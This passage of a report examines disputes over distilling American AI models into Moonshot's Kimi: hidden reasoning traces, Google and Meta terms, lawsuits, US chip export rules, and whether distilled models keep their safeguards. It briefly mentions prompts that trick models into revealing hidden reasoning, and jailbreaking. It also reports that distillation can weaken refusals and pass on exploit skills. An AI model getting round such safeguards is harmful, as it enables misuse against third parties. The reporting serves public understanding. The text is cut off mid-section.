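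The newer safeguards cause a different problem for software that edits a conversation in progress. Developers often have good reasons for such edits. An agent that has been working for hours may have produced more text than the model can take in, so the software replaces the early messages with a short summary. With GPT-6.2, an edit like this makes OpenAI's system discard the reasoning that came after the edited message. The model then has to reason again, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. Anthropic's system returns an error unless the developer has chosen to continue without the affected reasoning.

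Both companies offer tools to reduce the disruption. OpenAI recommends adding new messages at the end of a conversation instead of changing old ones, and it provides a function for shortening long conversations without losing the later reasoning. Anthropic has a similar function and a way to add or remove an agent's tools partway through a task. It argues that leaving earlier messages unchanged also saves money, because its servers can reuse earlier work. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps do not need to change anything.

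These tools keep customers' software running, but they do not resolve O'Shei's complaint, since the developer still cannot read the full reasoning. The companies argue that releasing it would be more dangerous than withholding it, because a competitor could use the traces to copy a model's skills in areas such as hacking without copying its safeguards.

Some customers will also have legitimate requests blocked. Anthropic puts the error rate of its classifiers at less than 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million, and it charges for them. 日本時事新聞 pointed out that OpenAI did not publish an error rate with its November results, so OpenAI's customers cannot tell how many legitimate requests it blocks to reach 0.2%. Developers who need to see every step can use an open-weight model or a service that returns the full trace, such as Moonshot's API.

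## Do Google's and Meta's terms forbid training a rival model on their outputs?

Google forbids training a competing model on Gemini's outputs, whether the customer uses the API, Google Cloud or the consumer app. Meta's licences for early Llama models ban using their outputs to improve other models, but its licences for models released since July 2024 allow it if the new model's name begins with "Llama". Google can close an account on suspicion alone. Suing Moonshot would be much harder, because Google does not claim to own Gemini's outputs and Moonshot is in Beijing.

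### Google's rules for Gemini

Developers who use Gemini's API must accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 23 March. The main rule is "You may not use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services". Moonshot sells API access to Kimi, which therefore competes with Gemini. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, found the March version still posted on 21 October, five weeks before the Reuters story.

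The same terms forbid customers from extracting or replicating the models behind the service (e.g., parameter weights). This rule applies less clearly to distillation, because a student model can learn to give similar answers without anyone copying the teacher's weights.

Businesses can also buy Gemini through Google Cloud, whose terms contain a broader ban. Google Cloud (2025) forbids customers to use outputs to "create or improve models similar to a Google Model". The word "improve" would cover using Gemini only to grade another model's answers. If Gemini graded Kimi's attempts at programming problems, Moonshot would be using Gemini's output to improve Kimi, even if Kimi never trained on text that Gemini wrote. This wording dates from December 2025, and a change log from Google Cloud (2026) lists only new names and definitions for the AI restrictions up to July 2026.

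Google Cloud makes two exceptions. Customers may use outputs to fine-tune or distil one of Google's own models, but Google keeps the rights to the resulting model. They may also rent Google's machines to build a competing model, as long as they do not use a closed Google model to do it.

The consumer rule is the broadest. Google (2026), in general terms of service that took effect on 30 July, prohibits "using AI-generated content from our services to develop machine learning models". The rule applies whether or not the new model competes with Gemini, so a student who trained a small poetry model on the Gemini app's poems would break it too. These general terms do not cover everything Google sells. Most of its developer APIs and paid business products have their own terms, according to Google's *List of services & service-specific additional terms*.

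Google did not write these bans in response to Kimi. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) already prohibited using its services to develop machine learning models in March 2023, the month Moonshot was founded. The February 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* also included the ban on competing models.

Three other Google rules could matter, although none of them is mainly about distillation.

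- **Location.** Customers may use the Gemini API only in a region where Google offers it. Singapore and Japan are on the list and mainland China is not. An account in Singapore would satisfy this rule but not the ban on competing models.
- **Preview models.** Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict unfinished models to testing and forbid customers to disclose the outputs to third parties. On Google's main business platform, several models are exempt, including Gemini 3.1 Pro but no Gemini 4 model. Gemini 4 may be missing simply because it is no longer a preview.
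- **Harmful uses.** Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy mainly concerns deception and harmful content, as a July summary by ConductAtlas (2026) shows. It also forbids getting around safety filters and protections against abuse, which could apply to prompts that trick Gemini into revealing hidden reasoning.

### Gemma and Llama

Google is more permissive with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The licence for Gemma 3 and earlier versions allows distillation, but a model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like Gemma counts as a derivative, and anyone who distributes it must pass on Google's restrictions on harmful uses. With Gemma 4 in April 2026, Google switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on the use of outputs. But Gemma models are far smaller than Kimi K3, so they are unlikely to replace Claude or GPT-6 Astra.

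Meta dropped its ban after about a year. The licences for Llama 2 (July 2023) and Llama 3 (April 2024) prohibited using the model or its outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama itself. The Llama 3.1 licence of 23 July 2024 allows developers to train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Llama 4, released in April 2025, has the same condition.

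If Moonshot trained Kimi K4 on Llama 4's answers, it could therefore comply by calling the model "Llama Kimi K4". Selling it as "Kimi K4" would break the licence, even though the training itself was allowed. DeepSeek had a similar naming problem in January 2025. It fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from R1 and called the larger one "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B", which includes "Llama" but not at the start, where Meta requires it.

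Muse Spark Open, Meta's newer open-weight model, has to be judged by its own licence. Meta changed its terms on using outputs to train other models between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which came out only three months apart, so a Llama licence is weak evidence of what Meta allows for Muse.

### Meta's hosted models

A licence to download one model gives no right to use the outputs of another model that runs on Meta's servers. If Moonshot used a closed Muse model, whether it could train a rival on the outputs would depend on the terms of the service it used. Those terms probably forbid it, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have such a ban, but this is not certain because Meta has been more permissive with Llama than those companies have been with their models.

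The rules are clearer for Meta's consumer products. Meta's general terms have long prohibited collecting data from its products by automated means without permission. A program that sent thousands of questions to the Meta AI app and saved the replies would break that rule, whatever Moonshot did with the replies.

The table shows how the answer changes with the model and the way a developer reaches it.

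| Route | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Closed flagship through the company's own API | Forbidden if the new model competes with Gemini | Uncertain for Muse; depends on the terms of the service |
| Cloud service or authorised reseller | Forbidden if the new model is similar to a closed Google model | Depends on Meta's terms and the cloud company's |
| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller breaks Google's terms; its customer may never have accepted them | Similar, if Meta's terms forbid resale |
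| Consumer app | Forbidden for any machine learning model | Automated collection forbidden without permission |
| Downloaded weights | Gemma 3: allowed with conditions. Gemma 4: allowed | Llama 2 and 3: forbidden. Llama 3.1 to 4: allowed with the naming condition. Muse Spark Open: depends on its licence |

### Which versions of the reported conduct would break the terms?

Reuters did not name the models. By December, however, Chinese developers were reportedly targeting Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, which are both closed. If Moonshot opened its own Gemini account, collected answers from either model and trained Kimi on them, it broke Google's terms. That would be true even if it paid full price or used a subsidiary in a permitted country.

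Some uses of Gemini's answers would be allowed. Google Cloud lets customers run benchmark tests, and a customer can publish the results if it explains how to repeat the tests and lets Google benchmark the customer's products in return. Moonshot could therefore ask Gemini and Kimi the same 1,000 questions and publish both scores. But if its engineers then used Gemini's answers to decide what Kimi should learn next, they would arguably be using Gemini to develop a competitor.

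Moonshot might also have obtained the text without using Gemini itself, by buying programming solutions that a data supplier had generated with Gemini or by collecting answers that people had posted on public websites. The supplier would probably have broken Google's terms, but Moonshot would have made no promise to Google about that text. A court might treat Moonshot differently if it had ordered the solutions knowing that the supplier would use Gemini.

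The reported use of Meta's outputs could be anything from fully permitted to a clear breach of Meta's terms. "Meta models" might mean Llama 4, whose outputs Moonshot can use if it accepts the naming condition, or a closed Muse model. So even if the informant was right that Moonshot uses Meta's outputs, that does not show the use was unauthorised.

Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying customers' requests to Claude. Nobody has reported that Moonshot did the same with Gemini, but relaying requests to the Gemini app would break Google's consumer terms even if Moonshot never trained on the answers. Those terms prohibit services that appear to come from another company "when they actually originate from us".

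### Do the terms bind a reseller's customers?

Google Cloud's standard terms normally apply, with some listed exemptions, to customers who buy through an independent reseller that Google has authorised. Moonshot therefore could not avoid the ban on training rival models just by buying Gemini from an approved company in Singapore. However, some resellers' customers have evidently not accepted the standard terms, because in July 2026 Google clarified how its partners should deal with possible abuse by such customers.

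Google's terms would be harder to enforce against Moonshot if it bought Gemini's answers from an unauthorised reseller. A contract generally binds only those who agree to it, and a buyer on an unofficial marketplace may never see Google's terms. Google could try to show that the reseller had opened the accounts on Moonshot's instructions, which might make Moonshot a party to the agreement. Or it could accuse Moonshot of deliberately causing the reseller to break its contract with Google, which is a separate wrong under California law. For that claim, Google would have to prove that Moonshot knew about the contract.

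Google has a simpler case against the reseller. An older copy of its general API terms, archived by the free-software project GNU (2021), prohibits customers from sublicensing an API. The Gemini terms also make customers responsible for how others use the outputs they share. But a small reseller may have little money, and shutting it down would not remove the answers from Moonshot's machines.

### Closing accounts

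Closing accounts is the easiest remedy because Google does not need to persuade a court. Google Cloud may suspend a customer immediately over "any suspected violation" of its ban on competing products. Under the consumer terms, Google may act only if there is a serious or repeated breach, or harm to Google or others, and it normally gives advance notice unless that would, for example, compromise an investigation.

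Google's privacy promises may limit its ability to identify customers who train competing models on Gemini's outputs. For paid use of the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts and responses for a limited time "solely for detecting and preventing violations of the Prohibited Use Policy", and for legally required disclosures. The ban on competing models is in the terms of service, not in that policy. Google could therefore search the logs for attempts to get around Gemini's protections, but it is less clear that it could search them for a customer who asks ordinary programming questions and trains a competing model on the answers.

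Google can still use the account details, internet addresses, device identifiers and token counts for each prompt and response that it keeps. These could reveal, for example, 500 accounts that all sent 2,000-token prompts from the same network, without anyone reading the prompts. On the free version, Google may also use prompts and answers to improve its products and have people review them.

If a developer breaks the Llama licence, Meta can end it, and the developer must then delete the model. But developers run downloaded copies themselves, so Meta can't shut down a copy in Beijing remotely or by closing an account.

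### Suing for breach of contract

None of the reporting on the dispute up to early December 2026 mentions a lawsuit against Moonshot by Google, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic. A case could have gone unnoticed, but that is unlikely because the companies are so well known.

Breach of contract is the most natural claim, since the ban on competing models is clear and Moonshot would have accepted it when opening an account. The dispute would probably go to a California court under California law, because Google's general terms specify both. Google would have to prove that Moonshot trained on the answers. Google's records could show what Moonshot asked and received, but the evidence of how Moonshot used the answers would be on Moonshot's machines.

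Google would also have to prove a loss. Suppose Moonshot spent $1 million on Gemini's answers, and the next Kimi then took $10 million of business from Google. Google would have been paid for the answers, so it would need to show how much of the $10 million it would have kept if Kimi had been trained on other material. Nobody has measured how much Kimi gained from any teacher model, and the Gemini terms do not set a fixed sum for a breach.

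Moonshot could use a defence that Google has used. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, sued Google over lyrics in its search results, arguing that someone had copied them from Genius in breach of the site's terms. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York rejected the claim because it was too similar to a copyright claim, which only federal law could govern. If Google sued Moonshot, it would also be suing over text it does not own.

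The New York decision does not bind a court in California, and a promise not to build a competing model goes further than a promise not to copy text. A judge could let the claim proceed because of that difference.

California law also limits contracts that restrain trade. For contracts between businesses, its courts ask whether a restraint's harm to competition outweighs its benefits, rather than rejecting it automatically. Moonshot could point out that the restriction binds only Google's customers. In GNU's copy of the API terms, those customers acknowledge that Google may develop products that compete with theirs. Google could answer that anyone is free to build a competing model, as long as they do not use Gemini to do it.

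### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright is the weakest of the main claims. A company normally has to own a work to sue someone for copying it, and Google states in its API and consumer terms that it won't claim ownership of what its services generate. Regardless of that promise, American law gives copyright only to human authors, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture made by a computer program.

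*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), a legal commentary, adds that distillation does not copy the parts of a model that copyright might protect, such as its software code. A company might have a claim if its model's answers included long passages of instructions that its employees had written, but the claim would cover only those instructions, not the millions of other answers. Patents are also a poor fit, because training on a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method.

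Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Gemini's final answers do not fit that description well, since anyone with an account can request them. Sokhansanj considers a case in which a court allowed a trade secret claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could get a quote, but the defendants had allegedly collected enough to threaten the database's owner. The case also involved a private database and allegations of copied code, so it offers limited help to an AI company.

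Hidden reasoning is a better candidate. When Sokhansanj wrote in July, there was no evidence that distillers could obtain complete private reasoning traces, but he accepted that the case would be different if they could. OpenAI has since reported that distillers extracted hidden reasoning from its models, and it can cite its safeguards as evidence that it tried to keep that reasoning secret. Its potential claim is stronger than it looked then.

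Google would have more difficulty using this argument. It says it protected Gemini's traces from the campaign it reported in February. Unless a later attempt succeeded, a distiller would have obtained only what Gemini shows to everyone. American law allows people to discover a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly, so Google would also need to prove fraud or another improper method.

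Few lawsuits have tested these ideas. Sokhansanj mentions a recent one in which the plaintiff claimed that jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) was trade secret theft. Observers doubted that claim, and the parties settled before a judge ruled on it.

### Computer misuse

Sokhansanj thinks the most promising law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. It prohibits accessing a computer without permission, and both companies and prosecutors can use it. A claim would depend on how Moonshot got the answers, so Google would not need to own them or prove that Kimi was trained on them.

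Breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not broken this law when he took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database for his work, even though his purpose in this case was improper. A Moonshot employee who opened a Gemini account under a real name and then trained Kimi on the answers would be in a similar position.

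The legal position changes if a company bans someone who then evades the ban. Facebook, as Meta was then called, won such a case in 2016 against Power Ventures, a site that collected people's information from several social networks. Facebook had sent Power a letter ordering it to stop and had blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to new ones. The appeals court in California held that Power's access was unlawful from the time it received the letter.

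Google or Meta could therefore easily strengthen a future case by writing to Moonshot to withdraw any permission to use their models. If Moonshot then opened accounts under false names, its conduct would resemble Power's much more than the police officer's. Sokhansanj also cites a conviction of people who used others' login details to get records from a state website, so using stolen or borrowed accounts could create liability even without a letter.

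Anthropic has published more of the necessary facts than Google has. It has counted the fraudulent accounts it attributes to Moonshot, while nobody has publicly linked Moonshot to the suspicious Gemini accounts that Google was reportedly banning. Any compensation might also be small. A court awarded Facebook about $80,000 from Power, because this law mainly covers costs such as investigating the intrusion. A court order to stop would be more valuable if it could be enforced.

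### Enforcing a judgment in Beijing

Even a strong claim would face practical problems. American courts require a lawsuit to be formally delivered, which for a company in China normally means going through a government office in Beijing and can take many months. Chinese law also prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. Google might therefore be unable to get Moonshot's training records, the best evidence of distillation, even if a California court ruled that it had a right to see them.

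No treaty requires Chinese courts to enforce an American civil judgment. Some have done so since 2017 in commercial cases, but they can refuse if a judgment conflicts with China's public interest. A court could plausibly refuse on that ground here, because China's Ministry of Commerce has described distillation as a neutral and widely used technique. A private arbitrator's decision would be easier to enforce because both countries have joined a treaty on arbitration, but Moonshot would have to have agreed to arbitrate.

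Google could instead try to collect from Moonshot's assets outside China, such as payments from American customers. Moonshot would then have to weigh the cost of a legal defence against the risk of losing that business. Google might find it even easier to pursue an unauthorised reseller in Singapore or Japan.

The remaining option is to sue in China. Its revised unfair competition law, in effect since October 2025, prohibits businesses from obtaining another company's data by fraud or by getting around technical protections. A Chinese court could order Moonshot to produce its records, and there would be no foreign judgment to recognise. But Google would have to convince the court that Gemini's answers count as protected data, even though Google doesn't claim to own them or offer Gemini in mainland China.

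## How could US computing rules delay the next Kimi model?

A US Commerce Department rule could delay Kimi K4 because Moonshot depends heavily on Nvidia chips it rents abroad. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to supply advanced US chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese customers. Reuters reported that K4 might not arrive until mid-2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. The rule alone does not cut off all of that computing, and K4 might have taken until mid-2027 anyway.

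### How Chinese companies could rent chips abroad

American export controls already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China. Since November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has also required a licence to supply these chips to Chinese companies in other countries. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May that this requirement covers a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

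BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If a Moonshot subsidiary bought 5,000 Nvidia chips for a building in Malaysia, the seller needed a licence, but a Malaysian company that bought the same chips generally didn't need one to rent them to Moonshot.

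Moonshot was still pursuing this option two weeks before the rule. On 6 November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described Moonshot's search for chips at "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI hardware.

### What the new rule requires

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still regulates the chips, not the rental contract. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant" volume of computing. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid the licence requirement simply by not asking.

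The restricted customers are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Moonshot therefore could not avoid the rule by signing a contract through a subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers indirect access, so going through a reseller would not help.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, lists the items the rule covers, including advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. Many export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this one does not, so it covers a server built in Taiwan around Nvidia chips.

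The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. Suppose a Norwegian company bought 2,000 chips for European hospitals and later offered them all to Moonshot. It would then need a licence, even though the original sale was lawful.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue serving them. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips, but less so for one that plans to close.

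BIS will decide licence applications case by case. A licence to train K4 seems unlikely, because one stated purpose of the rule is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on US chips. The only exemption based on use covers commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, so Kimi would not qualify.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of smuggling or diversion unusually high in those countries. American companies are exempt from this part if they meet reporting requirements, but they still need a licence to provide large amounts of computing to Chinese customers.

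In its press release, BIS (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The rule is in force on an interim basis while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the computing threshold to be one of the main issues, so the threshold could still change while Moonshot is preparing K4.

### How many chips the threshold allows

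The licence requirement for data centres begins above 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of calculations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. If a chip supports several levels of precision, the highest result counts. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations per second:

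989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The same calculation gives lower numbers for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 (newer Blackwell, per graphics processor) | 60,000 | 200 |

Cornelißen gives nearly the same figures for the first two chips, about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. The GB300's high TPP comes from its speed at 4-bit calculations, which are useful mainly for running a finished model. It is only slightly faster than the B200 at the 8-bit and 16-bit calculations that developers mostly use in training. A data centre full of GB300s therefore reaches the threshold with much less training capacity than one full of B200s.

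These numbers are too small for pretraining a flagship. K3's pretraining would have taken about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations if Moonshot used as much text as it did for K2. An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, so 750 of them would need:

9.7 × 10²⁴ / (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32 million seconds, or about 374 days

If K4 had twice as many active parameters and were trained on twice as much text, its pretraining would take four times as long, or about four years.

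The same 750 chips could in principle take less than four hours to fine-tune K3 on as much text as DeepSeek used for R1. The rule therefore restricts pretraining far more than training on another model's outputs. It might make distillation more attractive to Moonshot, because a developer with less computing power has more reason to improve the models it already has.

Moonshot could not avoid the threshold by dividing K4's pretraining among ten small data centres. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to "linked" data centres, which share work and data over a network as if they were one. Pretraining needs such a link because the chips must constantly exchange their adjustments to the model. Answering customers' questions is easier to divide, because copies of Kimi in different cities do not need to exchange data.

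### Why Moonshot is exposed

Moonshot reportedly rents its computing and prefers overseas providers. Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If Chinese customers lost access to all foreign data centres, Z.ai would still have those chips, but Moonshot would have to find replacement computing in China.

Moonshot was short of computing before the rule existed. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of K3's launch in July because demand had outgrown its computing supply. A developer in that position has to choose between serving customers and doing research. K3's files take up 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, so one copy might need 16 B200s to hold both the files and users' conversations. At that rate, a data centre just below the threshold could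 run about 20 copies, with nothing left for training.

K4 was going to increase Moonshot's demand for chips. In late July, Chen (2026) relayed a report that K4 would be significantly larger than K3 and that Moonshot was looking for more Blackwell chips (*Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

The first visible loss came within a week of the rule's announcement, when Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to two sources in The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The new rule was a problem for the deal both because Indonesia is one of the five countries that need a licence for any large shipment of these chips and because Moonshot is a Chinese customer.

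If one Blackwell chip rents for $4 an hour, the $150 million contract Moonshot lost would pay for about 4,300 of them for a year, or 13 times the number of B200s at the threshold. If each chip did 9 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, together they could repeat K3's estimated pretraining in about a month. The actual contract may have covered fewer chips for longer, but it was probably large enough to matter for K4.

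### The chip allegations against Moonshot

In July, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using servers with restricted Nvidia GB300 chips and of using such chips in Thailand. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, linked the alleged chip use to K3's development.

If Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand, whether anyone broke the law depends on who controlled the servers. A supplier who sold them to a Moonshot subsidiary without a licence would have broken a requirement in force since 2023. But a Thai company that bought them for itself and rented them to Moonshot could have relied on BIS's published view that renting was not an export.

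The US government may not accept that defence. Morrison Foerster says the new rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centre projects for Chinese companies were legal. A company that rented chips to Moonshot in July might therefore face an investigation even if its lawyers had approved the contract.

How much Moonshot would lose also depends on whether the allegation is true. If K3 was trained partly on GB300s in Thailand, Moonshot's most useful computing was in one of the five countries under the tightest new controls. Cutting off overseas rentals would hurt K4 less if K3 was trained mainly on chips in China. Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used, but The Information reported that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial.

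### When Kimi K4 might arrive

The mid-2027 estimate may come from a single informant, and it assumes that Moonshot loses all access to overseas computing. The date is consistent with the six-month gap between Moonshot's recent releases doubling.

| Release | Date | Gap from the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 6 months |
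| Kimi K4 at the same pace | January 2027 | 6 months |
| Kimi K4 if the gap doubles | July 2027 | 12 months |

The six-month pace is a questionable guide to K4's timing because some of these releases took more work than others. K2.5 was K2 with further training, at the same size. K3 was a new and much larger model, released a year after K2. If K4 is also new and larger, as the July report suggests, a release in July 2027 would match the gap between K2 and K3. The rule could then have caused little or no delay, even if K4 arrived when Reuters' informant feared it would.

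To release K4 in January, Moonshot would also have had to do most of the computing before the rule could have much effect. It would have had to pretrain the model during the autumn, then spend weeks or months on post-training. Existing contracts can continue until 17 February, so K4 might still arrive in the winter if Moonshot had already secured the chips. If Moonshot was counting on the Indonesian deal for pretraining, a January release was probably already unrealistic when the deal collapsed.

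The rule probably did not cause the first delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The model was reportedly due in November, and the rule took effect with only 11 days of the month left, when the model should have been almost finished. One informant partly blamed the delay on safeguards against distillation.

The rule could further delay GLM-5.5, into early 2027 or later, one of Reuters' sources suggested. Z.ai might need rented chips for the last stage of reinforcement learning, or to serve new customers when the model launches. Its own data centre gives it some protection, but apparently not enough for the source to rule out a delay.

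Moonshot can also release another update like K3.1 Pro, which came out only three months after K3, before K4 is ready. That would give customers a better Kimi in early 2027 even if K4 were six months late.

### Could Moonshot rent chips in Europe?

None of the five countries with the extra licence requirement is in Europe, which gives Europe one advantage over Southeast Asia. A European company can still import Nvidia chips for its own customers without that licence, and it could rent a few hundred of them to Moonshot as long as Chinese companies' access to the data centre stayed below the threshold.

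Above the threshold, the main requirement applies everywhere, including Europe. Reuters reported that Moonshot had nevertheless stepped up its search there. It may have been looking for several small contracts, an operator willing to apply for a licence, or temporary capacity before the February deadline. Small contracts could keep Kimi running for customers and free Moonshot's other chips for training, but they would not provide a large connected cluster for K4.

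European companies may refuse even lawful business from Chinese customers. Under the rule, data centres should check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and they could lose access to future Nvidia chips if they make a mistake. Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. A small company with one Chinese customer and fifty European ones might decide the risk is not worth taking.

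Governments also have a reason to be careful, because BIS threatens to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips on countries that tolerate evasion. A European government that wants to build its own large AI data centres would take a considerable risk if it ignored evasion for Moonshot's benefit.

### Could Moonshot use chips in China?

Moonshot also planned to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters, but their chips are in limited supply and less powerful than Nvidia's. David Feith testified in June 2026 that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released three months earlier, was still behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

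Feith also cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with about 6.89 million for the United States.

Replacing the estimated 4,300 Blackwell chips from the Indonesian deal would therefore take roughly 21,500 to 34,400 of Huawei's best chips. If each Blackwell chip counts as one B300, that is between 3% and 7% of Huawei's estimated production for the year. Moonshot would be competing for those chips with much larger customers, including its own investors Alibaba and Tencent.

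Switching to Chinese chips would also take time. Much of a model's training software is written and tested for a particular kind of chip, so Moonshot would have to rewrite some of it and find new bugs before starting a long training run. Its experience optimising kernels should help, but Chinese chips look more useful for running Kimi in the next few months than for pretraining K4 on time.

The new rule could also limit the supply of some Chinese-designed chips. It gives designers in restricted countries fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their product is not an advanced AI chip. Chinese companies may therefore find it harder to have their chips made abroad, which would increase demand for chips made in China.

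Moonshot might instead get licensed American chips inside China. Under a January rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government reviews licence applications for some of these chips case by case. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm what the chips can do. The buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely, and the applicant must list remote users in China and several other countries. A Chinese cloud company could apply for a licence and rent the chips to Moonshot, but the US government would know that Moonshot was the user and could refuse.

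### Could a more efficient model make up the difference?

K3 is evidence that Moonshot can do a lot with limited computing. Yu said it was approaching leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively small resources. If Moonshot trained K4 with the same amount of computing as K3 and repeated the 2.5-fold efficiency gain it claims for K3, the result would be like training K3 with 2.5 times as much computing.

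That would still be a smaller step than the one from K2 to K3, which was roughly equivalent to an eightfold increase in computing. To take another step of that size without more chips, Moonshot would need to become eight times as efficient. It would have to find the methods for doing so through experiments, which also require computing.

A smaller K4 would take less computing power to train and serve, and Moonshot could release it sooner. It might do well on programming tasks, where good examples and reinforcement learning help most. But a smaller model stores fewer facts, and K3.1 Pro is already weak on scientific work. Moonshot reportedly planned a model significantly larger than K3, so a smaller K4 could arrive on time and still be less capable than intended.

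### How far behind could Chinese models fall?

The most common figure, nine months, is the DeepSeek researchers' October estimate of the lag if distillation stopped completely. The estimate came before the computing rule and does not measure its effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, puts the possible lag at "up to nine months" in a headline that also names export controls, Chinese chips and the distillation crackdown, so a reader could easily take the figure as the effect of all three.

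Slower releases alone could increase Kimi's average lag behind American models. Suppose each new Kimi flagship matches an American model that is four months old, and American models improve steadily. If Moonshot released a flagship every six months, the lag would grow from four months at launch to ten just before the next release, for an average of seven. If it released one every 12 months, the lag would grow from four months to 16, for an average of ten.

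Doubling the gap between flagships would therefore add three months to the average lag and six months to the longest lag. Updates such as K3.1 Pro would reduce both figures. If Moonshot also had to train K4 with less computing power, K4 might be more than four months behind at release, and the lag would be longer throughout.

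## Does a distilled model keep its teacher's safeguards?

A student model does not automatically keep its teacher's safeguards, and it cannot inherit those that run outside the teacher, such as filters and account bans. In experiments, distillation often weakens a student's refusals. But ordinary fine-tuning can do the same, and a cautious teacher can make a student more cautious. Independent testers have found weaknesses in Kimi K3's safeguards, but nobody has traced them to training on American models' outputs.

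### The safety argument

American developers object to unauthorised distillation partly on safety grounds. Anthropic argued in February that a student model could gain skills useful for hacking or making biological weapons, but was "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that limit their use. For example, Claude might help an engineer find faults in their own software but refuse to help a stranger break into a hospital's network. A student model trained only on the engineer's sessions could gain the same skill without any training in when to refuse.

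OpenAI made a similar argument about cybersecurity in November. Its student models gained an advantage on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software faults into working attacks, from training on exact reasoning traces from programming and defensive security work. Harmless-looking exchanges can therefore teach a model a skill that attackers want. But ExploitBench measures only skill, so the result doesn't show whether the student models would refuse an attacker's request.

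The Frontier Model Forum warns more cautiously that distillers can copy a model's capabilities "without necessarily replicating" its safety measures. Whether a distilled model keeps those measures depends largely on which ones the Forum means. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April that leading American companies use several layers of protection against misuse, with mixed success.

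| Safeguard | Where it operates | Can a student learn it from outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Inside the model | Partly, if the training data contains refusals or other cautious answers |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Separate programs around the model | No, but the student also misses the answers they block |
| Monitoring, identity checks and bans | The company's service | No |

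Moonshot could train Kimi on a million of Claude's answers and still have no system for detecting that a customer was planning an attack. It would have to build one itself, just as a developer that had never used Claude would.

### What happens to refusals

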